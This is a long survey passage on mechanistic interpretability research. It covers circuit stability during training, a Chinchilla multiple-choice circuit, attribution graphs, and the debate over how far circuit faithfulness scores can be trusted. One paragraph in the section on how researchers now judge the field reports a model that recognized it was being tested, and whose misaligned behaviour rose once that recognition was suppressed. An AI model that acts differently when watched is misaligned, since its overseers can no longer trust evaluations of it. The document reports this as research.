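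To test whether the algorithm changed too, Tigges and colleagues divided the IOI circuit into three steps and measured each one as follows:

share of a step = effect of ablating the heads in that step / effect of ablating everything that could act by the same route

For example, the denominator for the step from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers covers all components before the name movers. The shares were mostly above 50% in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. They stayed steady as individual heads joined and left the circuit.

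This supports a stable division of labour, but the test somewhat favoured that result. The researchers selected the heads for each role anew at every checkpoint, so they tested only whether some heads filled the role at that point. A share of 50% means that other components account for much of a step. The circuits also differ between models, since Pythia-160M's has no duplicate-token heads and the larger models' do.

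The negative heads in the Pythia models, also called copy suppression heads, lower the logit of the wrong name, as head 19.1 does in GPT-2 medium. Tigges and colleagues suggest that earlier components already predict both names strongly, so these heads suppress the one that occurs more often. Merullo and colleagues had wondered whether head 19.1 was helpful because of the model's scale. Size alone cannot explain the difference between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, since Pythia-160M is about as large as GPT-2 small and also has helpful suppression heads.

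Tigges and colleagues also measured how much each circuit overlapped with those at earlier checkpoints, dividing the number of components in both circuits by the number in either. Circuits were generally more stable in larger models, although the pronoun circuit could change considerably even late in training. Larger models also had larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of components was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for IOI and for "is" or "are", and 0.6 for pronouns. These correlations come from only a handful of models, which all share one design and one set of training data. The tasks are also easy enough for small models, and Tigges and colleagues warn that results may be less consistent on harder tasks, which allow more solutions.

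### A grammatical circuit that keeps changing

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (October 2026), Yao, Boguraev and colleagues traced one of these tasks down to single neurons. They examined how Pythia models choose "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". They used one model with a billion parameters and ten training runs of a model with 410 million.

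All the models learned the rule within the first 2% of training. At that point the smaller models had a median accuracy of 96.9%, compared with 91.7% at the end of training. The circuits kept changing after the behaviour had settled. In Pythia-1B, two heads in layer 15 first carried the information about number from the subject to the position before the verb, and later a head in layer 13 carried most of it. None of the models had the same three leading heads after 2,000 training steps as at the end.

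Many of the neurons stayed the same while the heads changed. In Pythia-1B, neurons that had fed the layer-15 head gradually came to feed the layer-13 head instead. The number of neurons at the subject needed for at least half of the effect generally fell, but not steadily: it was 42 at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. In two of the smaller models, it rose sharply when training briefly went wrong.

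Yao and colleagues then built a small circuit for the finished Pythia-1B from 18 neurons and the layer-13 head. They measured it by the agreement gap G, the average difference in log probability between the right and the wrong verb:

necessity = (G − G_ablated) / G

sufficiency = (G − G_swapped) / (G − G_other)

Mean ablation of the circuit reduced the gap from 3.48 in the intact model to 0.76 (G_ablated), which gives a necessity of 78%. Giving the circuit its activations from the sentence with the other subject ("keys" for "key") changed the gap to −2.29 (G_swapped). The gap is −3.48 when the model reads that other sentence (G_other), so the sufficiency is 83%. Using every MLP neuron at the same places, about 6,000 times as many, raised necessity only to 83% and sufficiency only to 88%.

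The circuit also worked on sentence types that the researchers had not used to find it. Its necessity was between 76% and 86% for subjects followed by a relative clause. On 80 sentences from Wikipedia, its necessity was 73% and its sufficiency was 82%. It failed when an adverb came before the verb. Yao and colleagues chose some of the neurons by hand. They do not present the circuit as the complete mechanism, since another head and neurons at the preposition also carry some of the information. They have no tested explanation for why circuits shrink during training.

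The study is consistent with the IOI result, since the steps of the task stay the same while the heads that perform them change. This limits what researchers can learn from a circuit diagram of a model that is still in training, because the list of heads may go out of date without any sign in the model's behaviour.

### Two heads are enough for a simpler IOI task

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) provides evidence that there is more than one way to do IOI, so similarities between IOI circuits in different models may not be due simply to a lack of alternatives. Adhikari trained tiny transformers without MLPs only on a symbolic version of the task. Each input has two different names, a repetition of one of them and a separator, and the model must output the name that occurs once. With six names, there are 60 possible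 inputs.

A model with one layer and one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 0.5. Its head copied both names equally and could not also work out which one to leave out. With two heads in the same layer, the model got every input right. The first head attends to the two names at the beginning and raises the logits of both. The second attends to the repeated name and to the one that occurs once, and its output points roughly in the direction of the right name minus the wrong one. If r and w stand for the directions of the right and the wrong name, the sum is

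(r + w) + (r − w) = 2r

The wrong name cancels out. This is only approximate, because the second head also writes partly in the direction of r + w.

Adhikari argues that circuits in models like GPT-2 may be more complicated than the task requires because the same heads have to serve many other tasks. That is plausible, and it fits the finding that GPT-2 medium reuses its mover heads. But every training batch for the tiny model contained all 60 inputs, so its perfect score doesn't show that it could handle a new one, and it never had to process varied sentences. The result does show that the chain from induction heads through inhibition heads to mover heads is not the only possible solution. GPT-2 and Pythia more likely both use that chain because of something they share, such as training on ordinary text.

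### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

Most of these models have fewer than 3 billion parameters. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, applied the same methods to Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. They gave it multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of school and professional knowledge, in six subjects it was good at. They studied only how the model finds the letter that matches the answer, not how it knows the answer.

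Small models could not match answers to their letters. On the standard version of the test, Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time, while a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 26%, about the same as guessing. The smaller model scored 32% when the researchers used the text of the answers instead, so it had some knowledge that it could not connect to a letter.

#### What the researchers could locate

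Lieberum and colleagues calculated how much each component adds directly to the logit of the right letter, relative to the other three letters. Forty-five components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the total positive contribution. When the researchers copied the activations of these 45 from one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the answer to the first question. Mostly the same components were responsible for the answers to a simpler set of questions that required no knowledge.

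One group of heads, called correct letter heads, attends from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copies it. These heads get their information from others that attend to the text of the right answer, most prominently head 18 of layer 24. Merullo and colleagues later took the name "content gatherer" from these other heads. In both models, one group of heads collects information about what to look for, and a second group uses it to pick an item from a list and copy it. The similarity is in how the roles are described, and neither study tested whether the heads work alike internally.

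#### What resisted explanation

Lieberum and colleagues also studied what information the correct letter heads use to recognize the right letter. They could reduce each head's queries and keys to three dimensions without making the head worse at the task. They guessed that these dimensions encode a position in a list, such as "second item", and tested this by changing the prompts.

| Change to the prompt | Result with the three dimensions |
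|---|---|
| Other punctuation between the answers, or no introduction | About as good as before |
| Random capital letters instead of A, B, C and D | A third to a half of the effect remains |
| Numbers instead of letters | The heads seem to contribute nothing, and the model itself does badly |

The heads therefore seem to use both general information about position and something specific to the letters A to D. The researchers wrote a short program to describe what a correct letter head does, but warned that its variable names are only roughly right. The program would not reliably predict how the head treats a list with labels such as 1, 2, C and D.

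The two components with the largest direct contributions had a much smaller effect when the researchers patched them and let the rest of the model respond. Backup behaviour like that in the IOI circuit is one possible reason, but the researchers found no satisfying explanation. Most of the 13 MLPs helped with only one or two of the letters, and some heads attended mainly to a single letter whatever the right answer was. Good performance on the test may therefore come from a mixture of general and very specific parts.

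The study shows that the methods for finding components work in a model more than 500 times the size of GPT-2 small, but it is less encouraging about understanding what those components compute. Lieberum and colleagues called their results noisy and at times contradictory. They also said the work was very laborious, even though they had left out the question of how the model determines which answer is correct.

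### Attribution graphs at Anthropic

In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers that used a different method, called attribution graphs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced the method and tested it on an 18-layer language model. The companion paper applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic then offered to the public. An attribution graph traces the steps from one prompt to the model's response. Its units are learned features, like those of the transcoders used on the greater-than task, so none of its parts can be matched directly with a name mover or an inhibition head.

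The graphs did show some reuse at a more general level. Willison (2025), in a short notice of the papers, points to the finding that Claude used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, describes one pattern in two quite different tasks. When writing a rhyming line, Claude chose the last word first and built a sentence that led to it. In a mathematical example, it started from the number the calculation was supposed to produce and found steps that ended there.

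These patterns resemble the reuse of mover heads because one strategy serves several tasks. They do not replicate the earlier circuits, since the units and tasks both differ. Each graph describes a single prompt, so how far a circuit generalizes is a separate question for each graph.

### How researchers now judge this work

Some researchers concluded that circuit studies had produced too little. *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* describes IOI as still the most interesting circuit found in any language model and calls this "pretty damning". Its author argues that if the approach worked well, researchers would by now have mapped many circuits in open 7-billion-parameter models. The author also complains that researchers cannot agree on what a feature is.

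Neel Nanda, who had worked on the modular addition, Othello and Chinchilla studies, came to a similar view more gradually. According to his MATS profile page, *Neel Nanda*, he has been more pessimistic about ambitious interpretability since mid-2024. In late 2025 his team announced in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. It would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, then measure progress on concrete test tasks.

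One reason the team gave was that progress towards full explanations, including its own, had been disappointing. It also said that most existing techniques struggled with the behaviours that now mattered, which involve large models and long sequences of reasoning and action. A third reason was that self-repair, as in the IOI circuit, made ablation results hard to interpret.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used an example from Anthropic to argue for simpler methods. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it often recognized that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, without needing to find a circuit. In an interview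 with 80,000 Hours, Nanda similarly praised probes as "really simple, really boring" but effective.

The example shows that partial knowledge can be enough for an important task, but it does not test whether a detailed circuit would have told the researchers more, such as why the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Google DeepMind still lists the linear representation of the board in Othello as a discovery that one would not have thought to look for, and calls full reverse-engineering one bet among several. It also accepts explanations as useful if they lead to predictions that can fail. The colour experiment in GPT-2 medium meets that standard, because researchers used knowledge of one circuit to predict how heads would respond in another task, though this did not give them a practical way to correct the model.

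*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by a researcher who works on circuits at OpenAI, defends the original goal. It argues that a method may stop working on future models without warning if nobody knows why it works now. It also claims clear progress since the IOI circuit, which has more than two dozen heads of 64 channels each. The author's team trained models with few connections and explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Those circuits also passed a somewhat harder test, in which mean ablation used averages over all the training text instead of over sentences for one task.

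The comparison with IOI is not quite fair, as the author partly acknowledges. The team built new models to be easy to understand, while the IOI study explained an existing model. Parts chosen at random from the new models are also much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. The author expects the technique can be extended to existing models, but this is a guess.

One commenter objected that no person could hold every detail of a large model in mind, and that answering even one question completely requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. The commenter had once been more hopeful about good approximate answers, but said that self-repair and negative heads made these difficult in practice too. Another commenter asked whether researchers might find a valid explanation for every small region of the data and still have none for the model as a whole. This is a more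 general form of the objection about separate circuits.

A post from Stanford, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, falls between the two camps. It argues that deep causal theories have always proved useful in science and engineering, and that scepticism about a new theory is no reason to give up on theories. But it urges researchers to analyse problems that matter instead of toy problems that only illustrate a method. By late 2026 neither approach had displaced the other, and the survey by Barez and colleagues lists pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six current directions.

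## Whether the scores given to circuits can be trusted

The IOI circuit's score, 87% of GPT-2 small's performance, depends partly on what researchers put in place of everything outside the circuit. The score is also an average, so opposite errors can cancel. Readers can't tell from the percentage alone how well another subgraph of the same size would have done.

### How the test changes the score

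Miller and colleagues listed six choices that researchers make when they test a circuit by ablation.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Units of the circuit | Heads and MLPs, separate query, key and value inputs, neurons, or learned features |
| What to replace | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zero, a mean, the activation from another input, or random noise |
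| Token positions | All of them, or only those the circuit specifies |
| Direction | Corrupt a normal run, or restore a corrupted one |
| Where to intervene | In the circuit, or in everything outside it |

They compared seven published studies, including those on IOI, docstrings, greater-than and ACDC. No two had made the same six choices.

"Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust" retested the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit. The original test replaced the outputs of whole attention heads with their mean activations, except for the circuit's heads at the token positions where the circuit uses them. Changing what was replaced, what it was replaced with, or at which positions could push the circuit's score above 100% or below 0%.

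| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Replace edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Use resampled activations instead of means | Lower, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes |
| Ignore the circuit's token positions | Lower |
| Compute the means from more sentences | Higher |
| Test only sentences with the right name second | Higher than with the right name first |

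The median score was well over 100% when the test replaced edges and took token positions into account. One might expect a lower score, because replacing edges also cuts connections between the circuit's heads that the published diagram omits. Miller and colleagues found the result worrying because that version of the test comes closest to what the IOI study proposed.

No simple correction would make the scores comparable, because the same change can raise one circuit's score and lower another's. Respecting token positions raised the IOI circuit's score but lowered the docstring circuit's. Testing edges can also raise or lower a score. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested circuits in Pythia models by keeping only the selected edges. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher under a common, more lenient test, which keeps every outgoing edge of any component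 with at least one selected edge.

#### Two ways to take an average

Even the order of the arithmetic affects a circuit's score. The IOI study averaged the logit differences first and then divided the circuit's average by the model's. It would be equally valid to calculate a percentage for each sentence and then average the percentages, but the result can be different.

| Sentence | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit divided by model |
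|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 200% |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 137.5% |

Dividing the averages gives 2.5 / 2.5, or 100%, even though the circuit doesn't match the model on either sentence. Averaging the percentages gives 137.5%. If the model had a logit difference of 0.01 on a third sentence and the circuit had 1, that sentence would score 10,000%.

With the real circuit, averaging the percentages gave Miller and colleagues substantially higher scores than dividing the averages, and a few sentences scored tens of thousands of percent. Even in the middle half of the sentences, scores differed by up to 50 percentage points. The researchers concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences, and recommended also reporting its worst-case performance.

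#### The ablation is part of the question

Some of these choices determine what the circuit has to explain. With mean ablation over sentences of the same form, the IOI circuit only has to explain how the model chooses between names, while with zero ablation it also has to include whatever makes the model predict a name at all.

Miller and colleagues showed this with the compiled transformer that computes the proportion of x's in a sequence. One edge, from the input to an attention head, carries only the positions of the tokens. Zero ablation destroys this information, so a correct circuit under zero ablation must include the edge. Resampling preserves it, because positions are the same in every input, so a correct circuit under resampling can omit the edge. ACDC had appeared to fail on this model because Conmy and colleagues searched with resampling but judged the result against the edges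 needed under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for both, ACDC and its two rivals, which were adapted to search for edges, recovered the circuit perfectly.

In a circuit for recalling whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball, the replacement values even introduced a wrong answer. With everything in Pythia-2.8B mean-ablated, accuracy was about 33%, the same as guessing. With resampling, both the fully ablated model and the circuit scored 0%, because the replacement activations always came from an athlete in a different sport. The circuit was meant to locate where the model recalls the fact, so this does not refute the claim made for it, but the 0% alone would mislead a reader.

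### Statistical tests of six circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) replaced the percentage with tests that a circuit can pass or fail. The tests cover roughly the same properties as the IOI study's three criteria, but use statistical comparisons instead of a search through sets of heads.

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should outperform the model about half the time. It fails if the data show that this share differs from 50% by more than 10 percentage points.
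- Independence: once the circuit is ablated, how well the remaining model does on a prompt should be unrelated to how well the full model does on it. Otherwise, some information relevant to the task remains outside the circuit.
- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To get examples of irrelevant edges, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and then removed an edge from each path.

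| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled: share of x's | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Compiled: reverse a list | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, two-layer model | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass (disputed) |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Only the two circuits that a compiler built into their models passed every test. The paper's main text lists the docstring circuit as minimal, but according to its appendix, only the induction and compiled circuits passed the minimality test, and fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges mattered significantly more than irrelevant ones.

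All four circuits found in trained models clearly failed the equivalence test. The IOI circuit outperformed GPT-2 small on 24% of prompts, and the other three outperformed their models on 3% to 10%. But the test measures only how often a circuit outperforms the model, not by how much. A circuit that recovered 99% of the model's logit difference on every prompt would never outperform it, so a circuit can fail the test and still closely approximate the model.

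The minimality failures are easier to interpret. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit, without much effect on faithfulness, so both circuits evidently contain many unnecessary edges.

There are reasons for some caution about the induction circuit's good results. Shi and colleagues tested the circuit with zero ablation, the same method ACDC had used to find it. The dataset also had only 40 text sequences. A circuit passes the independence test when the data show no significant relationship, which is more likely with little data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real failure.

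The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random subgraphs containing 90% of the model's edges. The docstring and induction circuits outperformed random subgraphs containing 30% of the edges. All four circuits are therefore far better than chance, although none is an exact account of its model.

Ablating the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than ablating the whole model, but only with resampling, which replaces activations with those from other inputs. Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality, because that damage can depend on the replacement data.

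### Causal scrubbing

None of these tests checks what the parts of a circuit compute, but an earlier and stricter standard, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), does. It requires a hypothesis to include a graph of the model's computation, a simpler graph in human terms, and a mapping from each step of the simpler graph to the corresponding model component.

Suppose that a model receives three numbers and has to determine whether either of the first two is greater than 3. A hypothesis might be that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, and component D combines the results, while the third number and component C do not matter. If so, two kinds of replacement should leave the model's performance unchanged:

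1. Replace a component's output with its output on any input that is equivalent under the hypothesis. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both start with a number above 3, so A's outputs on them should be interchangeable.
2. Replace anything that should not matter with its value on a random input. This applies to C, and also to the second and third numbers where they feed into A.

Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows. It starts at the output and works back along every path to the input, choosing a new random input at each step. If the model then does worse, some difference that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant must matter.

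Swapping a component's outputs between inputs that a hypothesis treats as equivalent is a demanding test of that hypothesis. In the IOI study, Wang and colleagues tested whether the S-inhibition heads pass on only the position of the repeated name. They swapped the heads' outputs between sentences with different names in the same pattern, which should have had no effect if the hypothesis were true. The logit difference fell by almost a third, so the hypothesis is false.

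Redwood Research preferred resampling to zero or mean ablation because resampling keeps the natural variation of a component's output and removes only its connection to the current input. Redwood applied the method to induction heads and to a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced. The method cannot rule out every wrong hypothesis, because it checks only whether inputs that should be equivalent are interchangeable. A full test is also often impractical, as Miller and colleagues note, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. The path-patching method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues is a simpler version that doesn't require an explanation of each component.

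### The subspace illusion

A further problem arises when researchers look for units smaller than a head or an MLP. They may patch only one direction in a component's activations, hoping to change a single feature. If a and b are a component's activations on two prompts and v is a direction of length 1, patching from the first prompt into the second gives

b + (v·a − v·b) v

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that patching activations along a direction v can change the model's answer in exactly the expected way even if the model does not normally use v. For the patch to work, v must differ between the two prompts, and a change along v must be able to affect the output. But v can get these properties from two unrelated directions, a "disconnected" one that varies with the feature but has no effect on the output, and a "dormant" one that could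 affect the output but normally stays constant. Patching along their sum uses the variation in the disconnected direction to activate the dormant one.

Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x. It has three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third, so only the third unit carries x to the output. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that combines the first two units equally, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch therefore appears to have found where the network stores x, even though it left the third unit unchanged.

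#### The illusion in the IOI task

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds directions by gradient descent, to look for a direction that represents whether the right name comes first or second. They searched the layer 8 MLP at the final token, which the IOI study had not found important, and the residual stream just after it. They then patched between sentences with the two names in opposite order, and the table shows the percentage of the logit difference that each patch removed. Above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

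| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Patching one direction in the MLP removed nearly half of the logit difference, but patching the whole MLP slightly increased it. Most of the direction's effect came from a part that cannot influence the output by itself. This can easily happen in an MLP because it compresses 3,072 hidden values into 768 outputs, which leaves at least 2,304 dimensions that have no effect on their own. Makelov and colleagues found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. This is strong evidence that a successful patch does not show that the model learned the feature in training.

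The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks, and the S-inhibition heads write to it, as expected from the IOI circuit. Every later component at that position reads from the residual stream, so the signal cannot bypass the patch.

The illusion also occurred when they patched facts in GPT-2 XL, for instance to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They argue that it explains why researchers had been able to edit a fact by changing an MLP that did not seem to store it.

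#### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that activations naturally vary along directions that don't affect the output, so a faithful direction can also have a disconnected part.

To show that the test rejects faithful directions, Wu and colleagues applied it to the third unit of the small network, which Makelov and colleagues consider the faithful one. After removing the disconnected part of its direction, they got an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject it. But this calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter than length 1. Wu and colleagues state that restoring its length would make the effect larger, and doing so gives hidden values of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5 again. The same happens with the supposedly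 illusory direction, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The example therefore shows that the test cannot separate the two cases here, but not that it rejects faithful directions. Makelov and colleagues had already called the distinction artificial in this network.

Wu and colleagues object to how success was measured in the IOI evidence. The MLP patch changed which name the model preferred in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream patch. They read this as a failure to find anything in the MLP. They also pointed out that a patch can halve the logit difference by lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, which makes no important difference.

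GPT-2 small's average logit difference here is about 3.5, so that extreme case does not describe it. Losing 46.7% of that difference lowers the odds from about 33 to 1 to about 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues also note that several components usually contribute to an answer, so a component that shifts the answer halfway is important. Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the experiment on facts, which is that the search used a single pair of facts for both training and testing and so could easily overfit.

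The two groups agree on more than one would expect from their papers' titles. Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment with similar results and concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position. They disagree mainly about what to call a patch that works despite this. A circuit study has to locate the computation that the model normally performs, so such a patch is misleading whatever it is called.

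Comparing the effect of patching a direction with that of patching the whole component is a useful but not decisive check. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that patching even the direction Makelov and colleagues validated had a larger effect (140.7%) than patching the whole residual stream (123.6%). It also notes that a learned patch can activate a dormant pathway without being larger than the natural difference between two prompts, so checking the patch's size is not enough to rule this out.

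### Several explanations for one network

Even if a circuit passes every test, another circuit with a different explanation might pass them too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined networks small enough to check all the possibilities. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

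A network can compute XOR from simpler logical steps in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Or it could check whether only the first is 1, check whether only the second is, and accept either case. These explanations are incompatible because they involve different intermediate results.

Méloux and colleagues searched in both of the usual directions. Starting from circuits, they found 85 subgraphs that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543. Starting from algorithms, they tested two candidates by looking for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as the algorithm's steps should. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

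Larger networks had more explanations. In the search that started from circuits, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers went from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four gates.

The argument is that meeting the accepted standard of evidence is not enough to show that a mechanistic explanation is the right one. Such an explanation is supposed to identify which algorithm a network uses and where. It is accepted if the circuit gives the right outputs, its internal values fit the interpretation, or interventions have the predicted effects. In these networks, incompatible explanations met that standard perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem, since several can be equally small, and one extra neuron is a poor reason to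 reject a different algorithm.

One can object that XOR is an unusually easy test for a wrong circuit to pass, because it has only four possible inputs and one output. A language task tests a circuit in many more ways. The result for networks with several tasks fits this objection. But a language model also has vastly more subgraphs to choose from. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to large models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears has to show why.

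Makou and colleagues provide some more reassuring evidence from real language models. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with a task that requires copying a token from an earlier sequence, and varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The 75 resulting circuits had different edges, even when the tokens were equally common. But edges found with one group of tokens also helped with the others, and in all models above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same search detected a real difference in small transformers trained to use two separate rules. ACDC had therefore probably found many versions of one mechanism, and a different list of edges is weak evidence for a different algorithm. The study did not test for differences between token positions or between features within a component.

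#### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Another response is to accept that there may be several valid explanations. On this pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it lets someone predict or control what the model does. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously and compare it with classical mechanics, whose two formulations describe the world differently but make the same predictions. They suggest that the view also settles much of the dispute about the subspace illusion, because a direction that reliably changes the model's answer is useful for control even if the model normally uses a different direction.

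A pragmatist can accept any of several competing explanations only if they agree on the cases where someone wants to use them. Two circuits can match a model equally well on the test prompts and still make different predictions about new ones. This happened with the original IOI circuit when a sentence repeated both names. A pragmatist therefore has to test an explanation on its intended use, and a claim about how the model really works needs evidence against the alternatives.

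### Proposals for better standards

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. The standard analysis found brain activity related to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the large number of comparisons. Methods for interpreting neural networks can produce similar false findings. In one demonstration, a probe partly predicted whether a film review was positive from the activations of a language model with random weights.

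The paper recommends running the same analysis on a control, such as a network with randomized weights, and claiming only what goes beyond the control. It also recommends reporting how much an explanation varies with the data and settings, and reporting all the explanations if several fit equally well. Many of these checks require little computation. A comparison with 20 random controls can give a p-value below 0.05, and controls such as shuffled labels require no retraining. Conmy and colleagues' test of ACDC on shuffled weights was an early example of using a control.

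Several proposals from 2026 deal with variation between searches. *Certified Circuits* offers guarantees of stability, because replacing the example inputs with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. *CircuitKIT* repeats a search on three samples of the data and reports how much the circuits overlap. It also reports negative faithfulness scores without rounding them up to zero, since a negative score means that the circuit did worse than the corrupted run. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* is for researchers who test many candidate circuits and decide as they go which to pursue. Ordinary error estimates can be misleading in that situation, so it provides ones that remain valid whenever the researcher stops.

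More precise estimates do not help if faithfulness is the wrong thing to measure. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and an edge-based form of subnetwork probing 30 times per task, then compared circuits of the same size found by the same method. In some cases, the more faithful circuit did worse on behaviour that the experimenters had held back for evaluation, so a researcher who relied on the faithfulness score would have rejected the better circuit. The comparison between circuits also depended on the kind of intervention used in the test, the same sensitivity that Miller and colleagues had found two years earlier.
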